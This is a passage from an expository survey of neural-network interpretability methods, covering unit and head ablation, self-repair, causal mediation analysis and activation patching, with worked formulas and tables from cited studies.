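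Since a unit can match an object without causing it, the second step was to force sets of units off, by setting them to zero, and on, by setting them to a constant chosen for each class of object. Bau and colleagues then computed the average causal effect:

δ = E[s(x_on)] − E[s(x_off)]

Here x_on and x_off are the images with the units forced on and off, s indicates whether the object is present at each location, and E is the average over many images and locations. If trees filled 30% of locations with the units on and 5% with them off, δ would be 0.25, before an adjustment that makes rare and common objects comparable.

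Most objects depended on more than one unit, and a layer of 512 units has too many subsets to test them all. Bau and colleagues gave each unit a setting between 0 (leave it alone) and 1 (force it completely) and used gradient descent to find the settings that made δ largest, with a penalty to keep the set small. In a GAN that generates images of churches, the trees thinned out but the buildings stayed as they switched off more of the units this procedure ranked highest for trees. Switching the units on at a chosen spot made trees appear there, in a style that suited the surroundings. They also improved the GAN's images by switching off units that produced visible flaws.

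The experiment is more convincing because it switches units both on and off. The formula for δ adds the two effects together, so a set of units could score well just because forcing it on produces trees, even if the network normally produces trees by other means. The church pictures rule this out for trees, because removing the units removed trees that the GAN had generated without intervention. In 2020 Bau and colleagues extended the work to image classifiers in *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network*. Their experiments support the view that some units have specific, recognisable effects, though accounting for an object usually took a group of units, as in the greedy deletions.

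### The return to single neurons in 2026

Researchers also lost interest in single units because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One famous unit in an image network was active for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few units packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was mostly wrong. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles", and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

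These percentages come from preliminary audits and depend on how many of a neuron's weaker activations the auditor counts. They estimate how well people can make sense of neurons, not how much the model depends on them. Morcos and colleagues had found many units with an obvious preference whose deletion made little difference. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, and the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. Like the selectivity penalty, this was an intervention on training, but Cammarata again measured interpretability. The essay is presented as a working hypothesis.

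Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports direct interventions on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons therefore do little at any given moment, but this does not show that the active ones are easy to understand.

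In another, more direct test, Tigges and colleagues deleted a neuron, had a second model predict from a written description how active it would have been on each token, and used the predictions in its place. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. A description that only sounded plausible would have produced the wrong values, so this result is better evidence that the description is accurate than an auditor's judgement that it makes sense.

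Researchers posting as inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the first test on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within a family, larger models needed more neurons, although these were a smaller share of the total. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, too many for a person to read through to explain one word. Some behaviours need far fewer. For example, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, could control subject-verb agreement in a language model with about 100 neurons.

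Work at Anthropic supports part of Cammarata's view using a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. It contributes "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

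That figure is a judgement about what neurons' outputs mean. Shone and Dunlap also intervened on the neurons. When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. In a second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they steered models with neurons' outputs about as well as with trained methods, so the outputs can be used to change behaviour as well as describe it. Switching neurons off gave a more familiar result, since they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, even though the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to that fact.

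## Deleting heads and neurons in language models, and the problem of backup components

Grammar suits deletion experiments because researchers can generate hundreds of sentences that differ in a single respect. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues tested whether an LSTM uses a few units or many to track whether a subject is singular or plural. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn and checked whether the network still gave the correct form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong form. Two units stood out because setting either one to zero lowered accuracy by at least 10% in some of the tests.

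| Sentences | Intact network | Unit 776 zeroed | Unit 988 zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets the guy | 100% | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets the guy | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car greet the guy | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| The boys near the cars greet the guy | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| Varied sentences from a corpus | 93.9% | 75.3% | – |

Unit 776 keeps track of a plural subject when another noun comes between it and the verb, and unit 988 does the same for singular subjects. Without these units, the network does little better than guessing on the hardest sentences. No single deletion mattered in short sentences, where a probe could decode the subject's number from the remaining units. After another noun, the probe tended to decode that noun's number instead. The network therefore has a second, more distributed way to handle short distances. The choice of test sentences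 matters because the corpus sentences alone would not have revealed unit 988.

Anthony Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, deleted neurons in groups. They trained several translation networks separately and ranked each neuron by how closely it matched a neuron in another network, on the theory that independently trained networks share what is useful. In an English–Spanish network, zeroing the top 50 of 500 neurons lowered the score by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. Zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 to 3 points. Zeroing just five directions, each a combination of neurons, lowered it by 15 points, so much of the important information did not correspond to single neurons.

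### How many attention heads can go

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed attention heads in an English–French transformer. The encoder, the half that processes the English sentence, has 96 heads. Only 8 of them changed the BLEU score significantly when deleted alone, and four of those deletions raised it. No single deletion moved the original score of 36.05 by more than 0.53.

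The model could not necessarily do without all the others at once. Michel and colleagues also removed heads cumulatively from the whole model, starting with those its error was least sensitive to. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads, and a version of BERT about 40%, before performance fell sharply.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian translation model, which lowered its score by only 0.15 BLEU. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty on open gates. Heads with recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject, were removed last. The encoder's other weights were also still training, so they could adapt to the missing heads. When Michel and colleagues removed about the same share of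 encoder heads without retraining, their model's score fell to around 30. The models differ, but much of the gap probably comes from retraining. Like Leavitt and Morcos with their selectivity penalty, Voita and colleagues tested what a network can learn to do without, which may be much more than a trained network can lose without retraining.

### What to put in a component's place

Apart from Voita and colleagues' work and the deletion of directions in the translation network, all these experiments replaced activations with zero. Other researchers use the component's mean value, or its value on a randomly chosen input, which is called resampling. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of harm that replacement can do. One is the loss of information, which the experimenter wants to measure. The other is "spoofing", in which the replacement makes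 later layers treat the input as a different one or gives them a combination of values that never occurred in training.

Suppose a unit's activation a is always 9 or 11, whichever answer is right, and a later layer computes this logit difference between the right answer and its rival:

logit difference = 4 − max(0, 8 − a)

Normally a is above 8, so the difference is 4. Replacing a with its mean, 10, or with a resampled 9 or 11 leaves the difference at 4, so the unit looks irrelevant. Replacing a with 0 changes the difference to 4 − 8 = −4, so the model gives the wrong answer and the unit looks essential. But the unit carried no information about the answer, and all the damage came from giving the later layer a value it never normally receives.

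Li and Janson propose using the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the model's normal output on input X, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, L measures the difference between the two outputs, and E is the average over inputs. Gradient descent approximates the best value of a. They tested heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences that it had to complete with the right name. For the median component, using the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as setting the component to zero, 17.7% as much as resampling it, and 33.0% as much as setting it to its mean.

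An optimal constant does the least damage by definition, but the difference is strikingly large. On this task, most of the damage from the usual replacements came from spoofing. However, the optimal constant method assigns zero importance to a component that always outputs the same number, even if later layers cannot work without that number.

### Self-repair

Spoofing makes a component look more important than it is. Later components can have the opposite effect by making up for the deletion, which researchers call self-repair. Measuring it takes three steps:

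1. Run the model normally and calculate the component's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the right answer's logit.
2. Delete the component, let everything after it respond, and measure the change in the logit. This is the total effect.
3. Compare the two. If a head's direct effect was 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3.

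McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that deleting a component often lowered the logit by less than the component's direct effect, even though later components may also depend on it. They gave Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind, 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and deleted whole attention layers by replacing their outputs with values from other prompts. In one example, layer 20 contributed more to the answer after they deleted attention layer 18. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

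Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also contributed to the repair by lowering it less after the attention layer promoting that answer was removed. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit of compensation against direct effect explained 92% of the variance, and almost all of the compensation came from the MLPs.

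Google DeepMind trained Chinchilla 7B without dropout, which rules out one obvious explanation for its backup components. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training may occasionally break components and so favor robustness.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, resampled single heads in several families of models and found self-repair on ordinary text. The repair was partial and very uneven. For the same head, later components might make up for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another. Part of the repair came from a few neurons that had been cancelling some of the head's effect. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, deleting the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

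Some of it involved no neurons or heads at all. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S, which is proportional to the stream's overall size. This is layer normalisation. Deleting a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the new divisor S′ is smaller too and everything left in the stream counts for more. If no later component responds, the change in the logit is:

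Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ = 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. Without the 2% rescaling it would have fallen by 0.5, so the rescaling hides more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers.

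Deleting a component may therefore have little effect even if the component contributed a good deal in the intact model, because later components or normalisation can compensate for its loss. Deletion is still informative, because this compensation is usually incomplete and a few components matter far more than the rest. Rankings are least reliable for components of middling importance, since the model may compensate for the loss of some more than others.

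### Is it really repair?

Rushing and Nanda discuss an explanation of "repair" that does not require spare components waiting for a failure. In this account, the residual stream holds a running guess, and each layer reduces whatever error remains in it. If one head has not corrected an error, a later head that is able to correct it can still do so. This would not cover every component, since they saw no sign of repair for some heads with basic functions, such as attending to the previous token.

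In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argued that compensation is opposition already present before any deletion. They gave four instruction-tuned models pairs of statements, one true and one false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on its verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, they moved their activations by degrees from the value for one statement (λ = 1) through the midpoint (λ = 0) to the value for its opposite (λ = −1). They then measured how much each of 81 later neurons or directions contributed to the verdict:

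contribution = own + γλ

Most contributions changed along nearly straight lines, whereas a spare part would show no change until the core signal had become weak and would then switch on. The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81, and for 52 of those it was negative, meaning that they contributed more as the core signal weakened. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the results at values in between fairly well. A deletion gives only one point on such a line, and the position of that point varies with the prompt and with whether zeros or means are used. That may be one reason self-repair looks so noisy.

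Ahmad and colleagues chose these directions because their weights linked them to words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for the rest of a model. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This is far below the earlier estimate, but that estimate was for heads on general text, whereas they measured individual directions on one task.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found similar opposition in models running normally. In five of seven open model families, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the model tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The next layer opposed a layer's contribution more strongly when they doubled it, and often added something in the same direction when they removed it.

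This pattern between neighbouring layers cannot fully explain self-repair, because GPT-2 shows self-repair without it. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the sources of repair in GPT-2 XL. With ten heads removed, the model recovered 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from remaining components contributing more to the right answer. The rest came from weaker suppression and from normalisation. Storing the weights at lower precision, which weakens heads without removing them, also led to repair.

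### Causes that hide other causes

Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as what philosophers call preemption. For example, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. Suzy's throw caused the break, even though the bottle would have broken without it. Mueller argues that preemption is easier to detect than simultaneous causes, such as two rocks hitting the bottle together, because researchers can delete the components they already know about and see which others then begin to matter. This works if the backups compensate only partly for the deletion. With full compensation, deleting the first component would have no effect on the output, and researchers would have no reason to start there.

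The computer scientist Joseph Halpern proposed a definition of causation that can handle preemption. As *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) explains, the definition lets us hold some facts as they actually were while testing what would have happened otherwise. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. When both rocks hit together, this test does not single out either thrower, because the bottle still breaks if we hold Billy's hit fixed and remove Suzy's throw.

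Mueller's other problem concerns chains of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the boulder did not cause the survival, since the hiker would have lived had it never moved. Causal dependence, in other words, is not always transitive. McGrath and colleagues give a toy network that behaves the same way, although they use it to illustrate erasure:

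y = x + f, where f = −x

Changing x changes f, and changing f alone changes y. Yet changing x and letting f respond leaves y at 0.

Researchers who keep only the components whose deletion changes the output can miss the steps that produced an important intermediate result. Mueller found an example in Pythia-70M, a small language model that can continue a numbered list. Earlier researchers had identified a feature that promotes the next item, but their diagram showed nothing leading into it. Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of on the output, and found earlier features that detect particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. Including every local influence would make the diagram too large to understand, so researchers must still choose which to keep.

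### Ways around compensation

Deleting heads together can expose backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied three heads that help GPT-2 small supply the right name at the end of a sentence. The logit difference was originally 2.57, and deleting all three heads changed it by only 0.28. Deleting eight known backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

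Gong and colleagues avoid testing every combination by measuring each candidate's effect with the three main heads present and again with them deleted, then ranking candidates by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Deleting other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups. Across eight other models, the method also completed circuits better than random choices did. But the experimenter must already know which heads to delete first, so the method cannot start from a pair that completely mask each other's effects.

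Another remedy is to restore values as well as delete them, as with the three-unit network. But the restored signal still has to pass through the later layers, and Patrawala and colleagues found that these layers counteract stronger contributions more strongly. Restoration may therefore also understate a component's importance.

Researchers can also measure a component's direct effect by changing it while holding all later components at their original values. This applies Halpern's idea to a network, because a backup that was inactive stays inactive. Gong and colleagues did something similar when they deleted the three main heads and froze the backups they had found. The logit difference then fell sharply, which is good evidence that those backups had been compensating for the deleted heads. Normalisation can still hide part of the loss if it is free to change, so Rushing and Nanda suggest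 freezing it as well.

A component's direct effect excludes its influence through later components. In Chinchilla 7B, for example, deleting early layers had large total effects, although those layers had almost no direct effect on the answer. A direct effect can also overstate a component's influence, because in a normal run later layers may cancel part of what the component adds.

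## Causal mediation analysis: measuring what passes through a component

Deleting a component shows how well a network performs without it, but not how much of a particular input's effect on the output goes through it. Medical researchers have a similar problem when a treatment works by more than one route, and interpretability researchers borrowed their method, causal mediation analysis. The borrowed term "direct effect" can confuse readers, because in mediation analysis it means the part of the input's effect that bypasses the component, while in work on self-repair it means what an attention head itself adds to a logit.

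### The drug, the headache and the aspirin

In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) imagines a drug that gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin for it, and the aspirin may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug can therefore affect the disease both directly and through the aspirin, the mediator. A manufacturer planning a version that doesn't cause headaches would want to know how much of the benefit would remain.

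The two routes can also have opposite effects. Pearl cites a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself makes clots more likely, so a trial might find little overall effect even if the pill directly caused clots.

Let Y(d, a) be a patient's outcome, where d is 1 with the drug and 0 without it, and a is the amount of aspirin. Let A(1) and A(0) be the amounts that this patient would take with and without the drug. Then:

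total effect = Y(1, A(1)) − Y(0, A(0))

natural direct effect = Y(1, A(0)) − Y(0, A(0))

natural indirect effect = Y(0, A(1)) − Y(0, A(0))

For the direct effect, the patient gets the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. For the indirect effect, the patient goes without the drug but takes as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take. "Natural" means that each patient takes their own amount of aspirin, not a dose the experimenter sets for everyone. Researchers usually average each effect over many patients.

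The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems, but not always in nonlinear ones. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing, the drug's total effect is 1 (recovery instead of no recovery), but its direct and indirect effects are both 0, because neither the drug nor the aspirin works without the other.

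### Why trials cannot measure this and networks can

The term Y(0, A(1)) describes an untreated patient who takes as much aspirin as they would have taken if treated. Nobody can observe how much that is, because the patient was not treated. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that separating direct from indirect effects requires special assumptions even in a crossover trial, where each patient spends one period with the treatment and another without it. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, added that without further assumptions, the natural direct effect does not correspond to any randomised experiment on the treatment, mediator and outcome. Some critics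 consider claims about this effect unscientific because no such experiment could refute them.

With a deterministic network, the experiment takes two runs. The experimenter runs the "treated" input and records the mediator's value, then runs the untreated input with that value inserted. The second run's output is Y(0, A(1)) for that input, computed exactly rather than estimated.

### From "nurse" to "man"

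Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used this method to study gender bias in GPT-2. A change of wording takes the place of the drug, and a neuron or attention head takes the place of the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. If "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities become 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. Vig and colleagues measure proportional change because the ratios vary so much between sentences:

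total effect = 13.1/0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

Finding the indirect effect of one neuron takes three steps:

1. Run the model on "The man said that" and record the neuron's activation at "man".
2. Run it on "The nurse said that", but overwrite the neuron's activation at "nurse" with the recorded value.
3. Divide the new ratio of "he" to "she" by the original ratio and subtract 1.

If the ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.21, for example, the neuron's indirect effect would be 0.21/0.14 − 1 = 0.5. To find the direct effect, the experimenter runs the model on the sentence about the man while holding the neuron at its value for "nurse".

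The total effect measures more than bias. A model that assigned "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse" would have a ratio of 1, but its total effect would still be 13.1/1 − 1 = 12.1, because "he" is the right pronoun for a man. A neuron with a large indirect effect may therefore represent the meaning of "man" and be unrelated to stereotypes about nurses.

### Which heads and neurons carried the effect

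Vig and colleagues tested five sizes of GPT-2. To test neurons, they combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 sentences. To test heads, they used Winobias and Winogender, two sets of sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two people. One sentence begins "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits the stereotype that the nurse is the woman, while "was screaming" makes the farmer the woman. They changed "she" to "he", recorded a head's attention weights at the pronoun, and inserted those weights into the run with "she". This changes which words the head draws information from, but not the information at those words.

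| Model | Total effect, Winobias | Total effect, professions | Sum of separate neuron effects, professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 0.07 | 0.12 | – |
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.12 | 130.9 | 6.8 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.25 | 112.3 | 4.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.77 | 116.0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.75 | 96.9 | 2.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.05 | 225.2 | 2.9 |

The network with random weights is a control. Its total effect on the professions dataset is almost zero, so the effect in the other models must come from training, not the architecture. The contrast is much weaker on Winobias. Vig and colleagues dropped the sentences there with negative total effects and the weakest quarter of the rest, which raises the average in any network. Without this filter, the total effect in GPT-2 small was 0.115 instead of 0.25.

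A few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the others. In GPT-2 small, changing just 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and the first six heads that the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so the result for all 144 includes some cancellation. One of the three strongest heads attends from the pronoun to the person who fits the stereotype. Vig had already linked this head to pronoun resolution from its attention patterns alone, and the intervention supports that interpretation.

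Changing 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and 57% of these were in the word embeddings or the first layer. This concentration in the early layers is partly due to the experiment's design, because Vig and colleagues changed neurons only at the profession word. Replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as changing the word, so the embedding layer must carry the total effect. The last layer's activations at "nurse" cannot affect the next word, because the model predicts it from the position of "that". Effects at the profession word must therefore disappear by the last layer, wherever the model stores stereotypes.

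### Whether separate effects add up

When Vig and colleagues added up the indirect effects of individual heads, the sum differed by 0.7% to 11.3% from the effect of changing all the heads together. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the sum was 4.0, but changing them all together had an effect of 112.3. They concluded that heads work mostly independently and that neurons amplify one another.

A measure based on ratios can produce this contrast even if components don't amplify each other's effects. Suppose each of 100 neurons multiplies the ratio by 1.05, whatever the others do. Their separate effects add up to 100 × 0.05 = 5, but their joint effect is 1.05¹⁰⁰ − 1 ≈ 130. The discrepancy almost vanishes when effects are small. Two heads that each multiply the ratio by 1.1 have a joint effect of 0.21, and their separate effects add up to 0.20. The head experiments had small total effects and the neuron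 experiments had very large ones, so the contrast may mostly reflect the size of the effects rather than a difference between heads and neurons.

The logit difference avoids this problem because it is the logarithm of the ratio. On that scale, each of the 100 neurons adds about 0.049, for a total of 4.9. Vig and colleagues repeated some of their analyses with three other metrics and found broadly the same patterns, including the concentration of effects in a few heads. That concentration is better supported than the claim that neurons amplify one another.

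Vig and colleagues also found that the direct and indirect effects of heads added up to approximately the total effect. This happens when changing a head has the same effect whichever of the two sentences the model is reading. The condition fails for Pearl's patient, whose aspirin helps only alongside the drug. To test it, they compared the two effects for every head and every Winobias sentence. A straight line fitted to the results had a slope of 1.04 and explained 78% of the variance, so the condition held fairly well, at least for effects this small.

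### Singular and plural subjects

Grammar is a cleaner test than gender bias because one answer is correct. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, changed the subject of a sentence from singular to plural, or the reverse, and measured how the ratio between the two verb forms changed. With their definition, the total effect is:

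total effect = (preference for the right verb after the singular) × (preference for the right verb after the plural) − 1

A model that favours the right verb by 50 to 1 in both cases has a total effect of 2,499. In GPT-2, the average total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000 when the verb came straight after the subject, and near zero when the weights were random. Putting an adverb between the subject and verb raised the total effect, and putting another noun there lowered it. Larger models did not consistently have larger effects.

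Finlayson and colleagues then measured the indirect effects of single neurons, using 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. When the verb directly followed the subject, as in "The athlete confuses", the effects of the strongest neurons increased up to the top layer. When even one word separated them, the effects peaked at the embeddings and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement, much as Lakretz and colleagues had found in an LSTM.

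There may be a simpler explanation if they changed the neurons at the subject, as Vig and colleagues did at the profession. In "The athlete confuses", the model predicts the verb from the position of "athlete", so neurons there can affect the prediction up to the last layer. If an adverb follows the subject, attention has to carry the subject's number to a later position, and after that, changing the neurons at the subject no longer affects the prediction. The longer sentences clearly need this extra step, but the rest of the mechanism could be the same.

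The results fit either account for XLNet, which learns to predict words in many different orders. Its effects fell to zero at the top of the network for every structure. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the varied word orders kept it from developing separate mechanisms. But XLNet also predicts each word from a separate placeholder position, so it always has to move the subject's number there, even in the shortest sentences.

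Finlayson and colleagues also checked whether different syntactic structures relied on the same neurons. In layer 21 of 24 in GPT-2 medium, grammatically similar structures shared more of their strongest neurons. The researchers showed this layer because it best matched their expectations, so the result needed confirmation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) has since reported overlap between different kinds of agreement in large language models. Finlayson and colleagues found no consistent results for attention heads, and *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) still describes how grammatical constructions share heads as largely unexplored by causal methods.

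### Choosing what to measure

Researchers had changed neurons and watched the output before 2020, but each study had its own way of scoring importance. The indirect effect gave them a defined quantity that they could calculate for any component and use to rank thousands of them. Mueller and colleagues credit Vig and colleagues with popularising this approach, which causal tracing later applied to factual knowledge. Their survey sorts the whole field by what researchers choose as the mediator:

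| Mediator | How researchers search | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers, or their attention and MLP parts | Test every one | There are few of them | Too coarse to explain a behaviour |
| Neurons and attention heads | Test every one, or search for good sets | They are parts of the network itself | Many have several unrelated roles |
| Directions that combine many neurons | Train a probe or another added model | Often easier to interpret | The added model may learn something the network does not use |

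A large indirect effect is not always informative. Everything the model computes has to pass through each layer, so replacing a layer's entire state with its state from another input gives the same output as that other input would. The indirect effect of a whole layer therefore equals the total effect, whatever that layer does.

Smaller mediators can be more informative, but they are harder to search. Testing them individually takes one run per mediator for each prompt, and there are far too many combinations to test them all. Vig and colleagues built their set of 10 heads by repeatedly adding the one that increased the effect most, which does not guarantee the best set. Another method needs less computation. It estimates the indirect effect by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient of the output, but this assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation.

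The ranking also depends on the pair of sentences and the method of scoring continuations. When Vig and colleagues replaced professions with "person" and measured the probability of "they", they found that the effects in GPT-2 medium were spread much more evenly across the layers, but they warn that the model may have been reading "they" as a plural. In a large version of BERT, a few heads seemed to carry most of the effect under one scoring method but not under another.

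A reliable indirect effect does not show what a component represents. "Nurse" and "man" have different gender associations, and only "nurse" is a profession. A neuron that responds to professions could change the pronoun when it takes its value from the other sentence, and its indirect effect would look like evidence that it represents gender. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need more pairs, such as "nurse" and "carpenter", and a prediction of what each swap should do if the neuron represents gender. Interchange interventions, which other researchers developed at about the same time, test such predictions with the same kind of swap.

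## Copying activations between runs: activation patching and causal tracing

Vig and colleagues measured gender bias by copying neurons' values from one sentence's run into another's. The same operation works on any part of a network and any pair of prompts. Under the name activation patching, it has become a standard way to find the parts of a language model that produce a behaviour. An experiment on why a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" would go like this:

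1. Choose a clean prompt that produces the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt that differs from it in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in".
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the value saved from the clean run. Let the later layers compute as usual.
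5. Measure how far the output has moved towards that of the clean run.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every component of interest.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the result of step 5 as a fraction:

patching effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

LD is the logit difference, here the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". If LD is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the patching effect is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75, which means that patching that one activation closed three quarters of the gap in LD between the corrupted and clean runs.

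### One operation with many names

Several lines of research use this operation under different names, some of which also have narrower meanings.

| Name | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | Copying an activation between runs, in either direction |
| Denoising | Putting clean values into a corrupted run |
| Noising, resample ablation | Putting corrupted values into a clean run |
| Causal tracing | Denoising, often only when random noise provides the corruption |
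| Interchange intervention | The same swap between a "source" and a "base" input, usually to test a prediction |
| Causal mediation analysis | Measuring indirect effects, for which the swap is the means |

Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the term "causal tracing" because it has two meanings. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) also counts overwriting activations with zeros as activation patching, and *PatchBench* (2026) uses "activation patching" for steering methods. In *The Hittite problem*, Arora wrote that interchange interventions shared a basic idea with path patching, a related method that Arora had helped develop, but was not confident that the two worked the same way in practice.

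### What a successful patch establishes

A successful patch shows that an activation carries information about the difference between the two prompts, and that the rest of the network can use it. Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" finds where the model handles the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that copying from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead find where the model represents the language. Patching between prompts containing "in the city of" and "in the country of" would find where the model selects which fact about the Colosseum to give.

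Activation patching does not reveal components that have the same activation on both prompts, even if the model needs them to answer. Suppose the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". A component that makes the model answer with the name of a country has the same activation in both runs, so copying it from one run to the other changes nothing.

Even a large effect does not show what computation the model performs. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda patched the residual stream of GPT-2 small on "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", with a corrupted prompt in which Mary gives the bag. In the early layers, patching at the second "John" affected the model's answer. After layers 7 and 8, patching at the last word did so instead, so information about the giver moves from "John" to the last word in those layers. The patching results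 would be the same whether the model detects at "John" that the name is a repeat and moves that result, or moves the name itself and checks for repetition later.

The result also applies only to prompts like the ones tested, since the same components may function differently on other text. A failed patch is even harder to interpret. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists three possible reasons for failure: the clean value may not fit the corrupted context, another circuit may do the same job, or the behaviour may depend on directions spread over several activations.

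### Restoring clean values or inserting corrupted ones

An experimenter can also save activations from the corrupted run and insert them into the clean one. As in the three-unit network, restoring a value tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour and corrupting it tests whether it is necessary, so the two directions can give different results. Suppose components A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the behaviour occurs when the output is 1.

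| Rule for the output | Corrupted run with A restored | Clean run with A corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 0: A appears irrelevant | 0: A appears essential |
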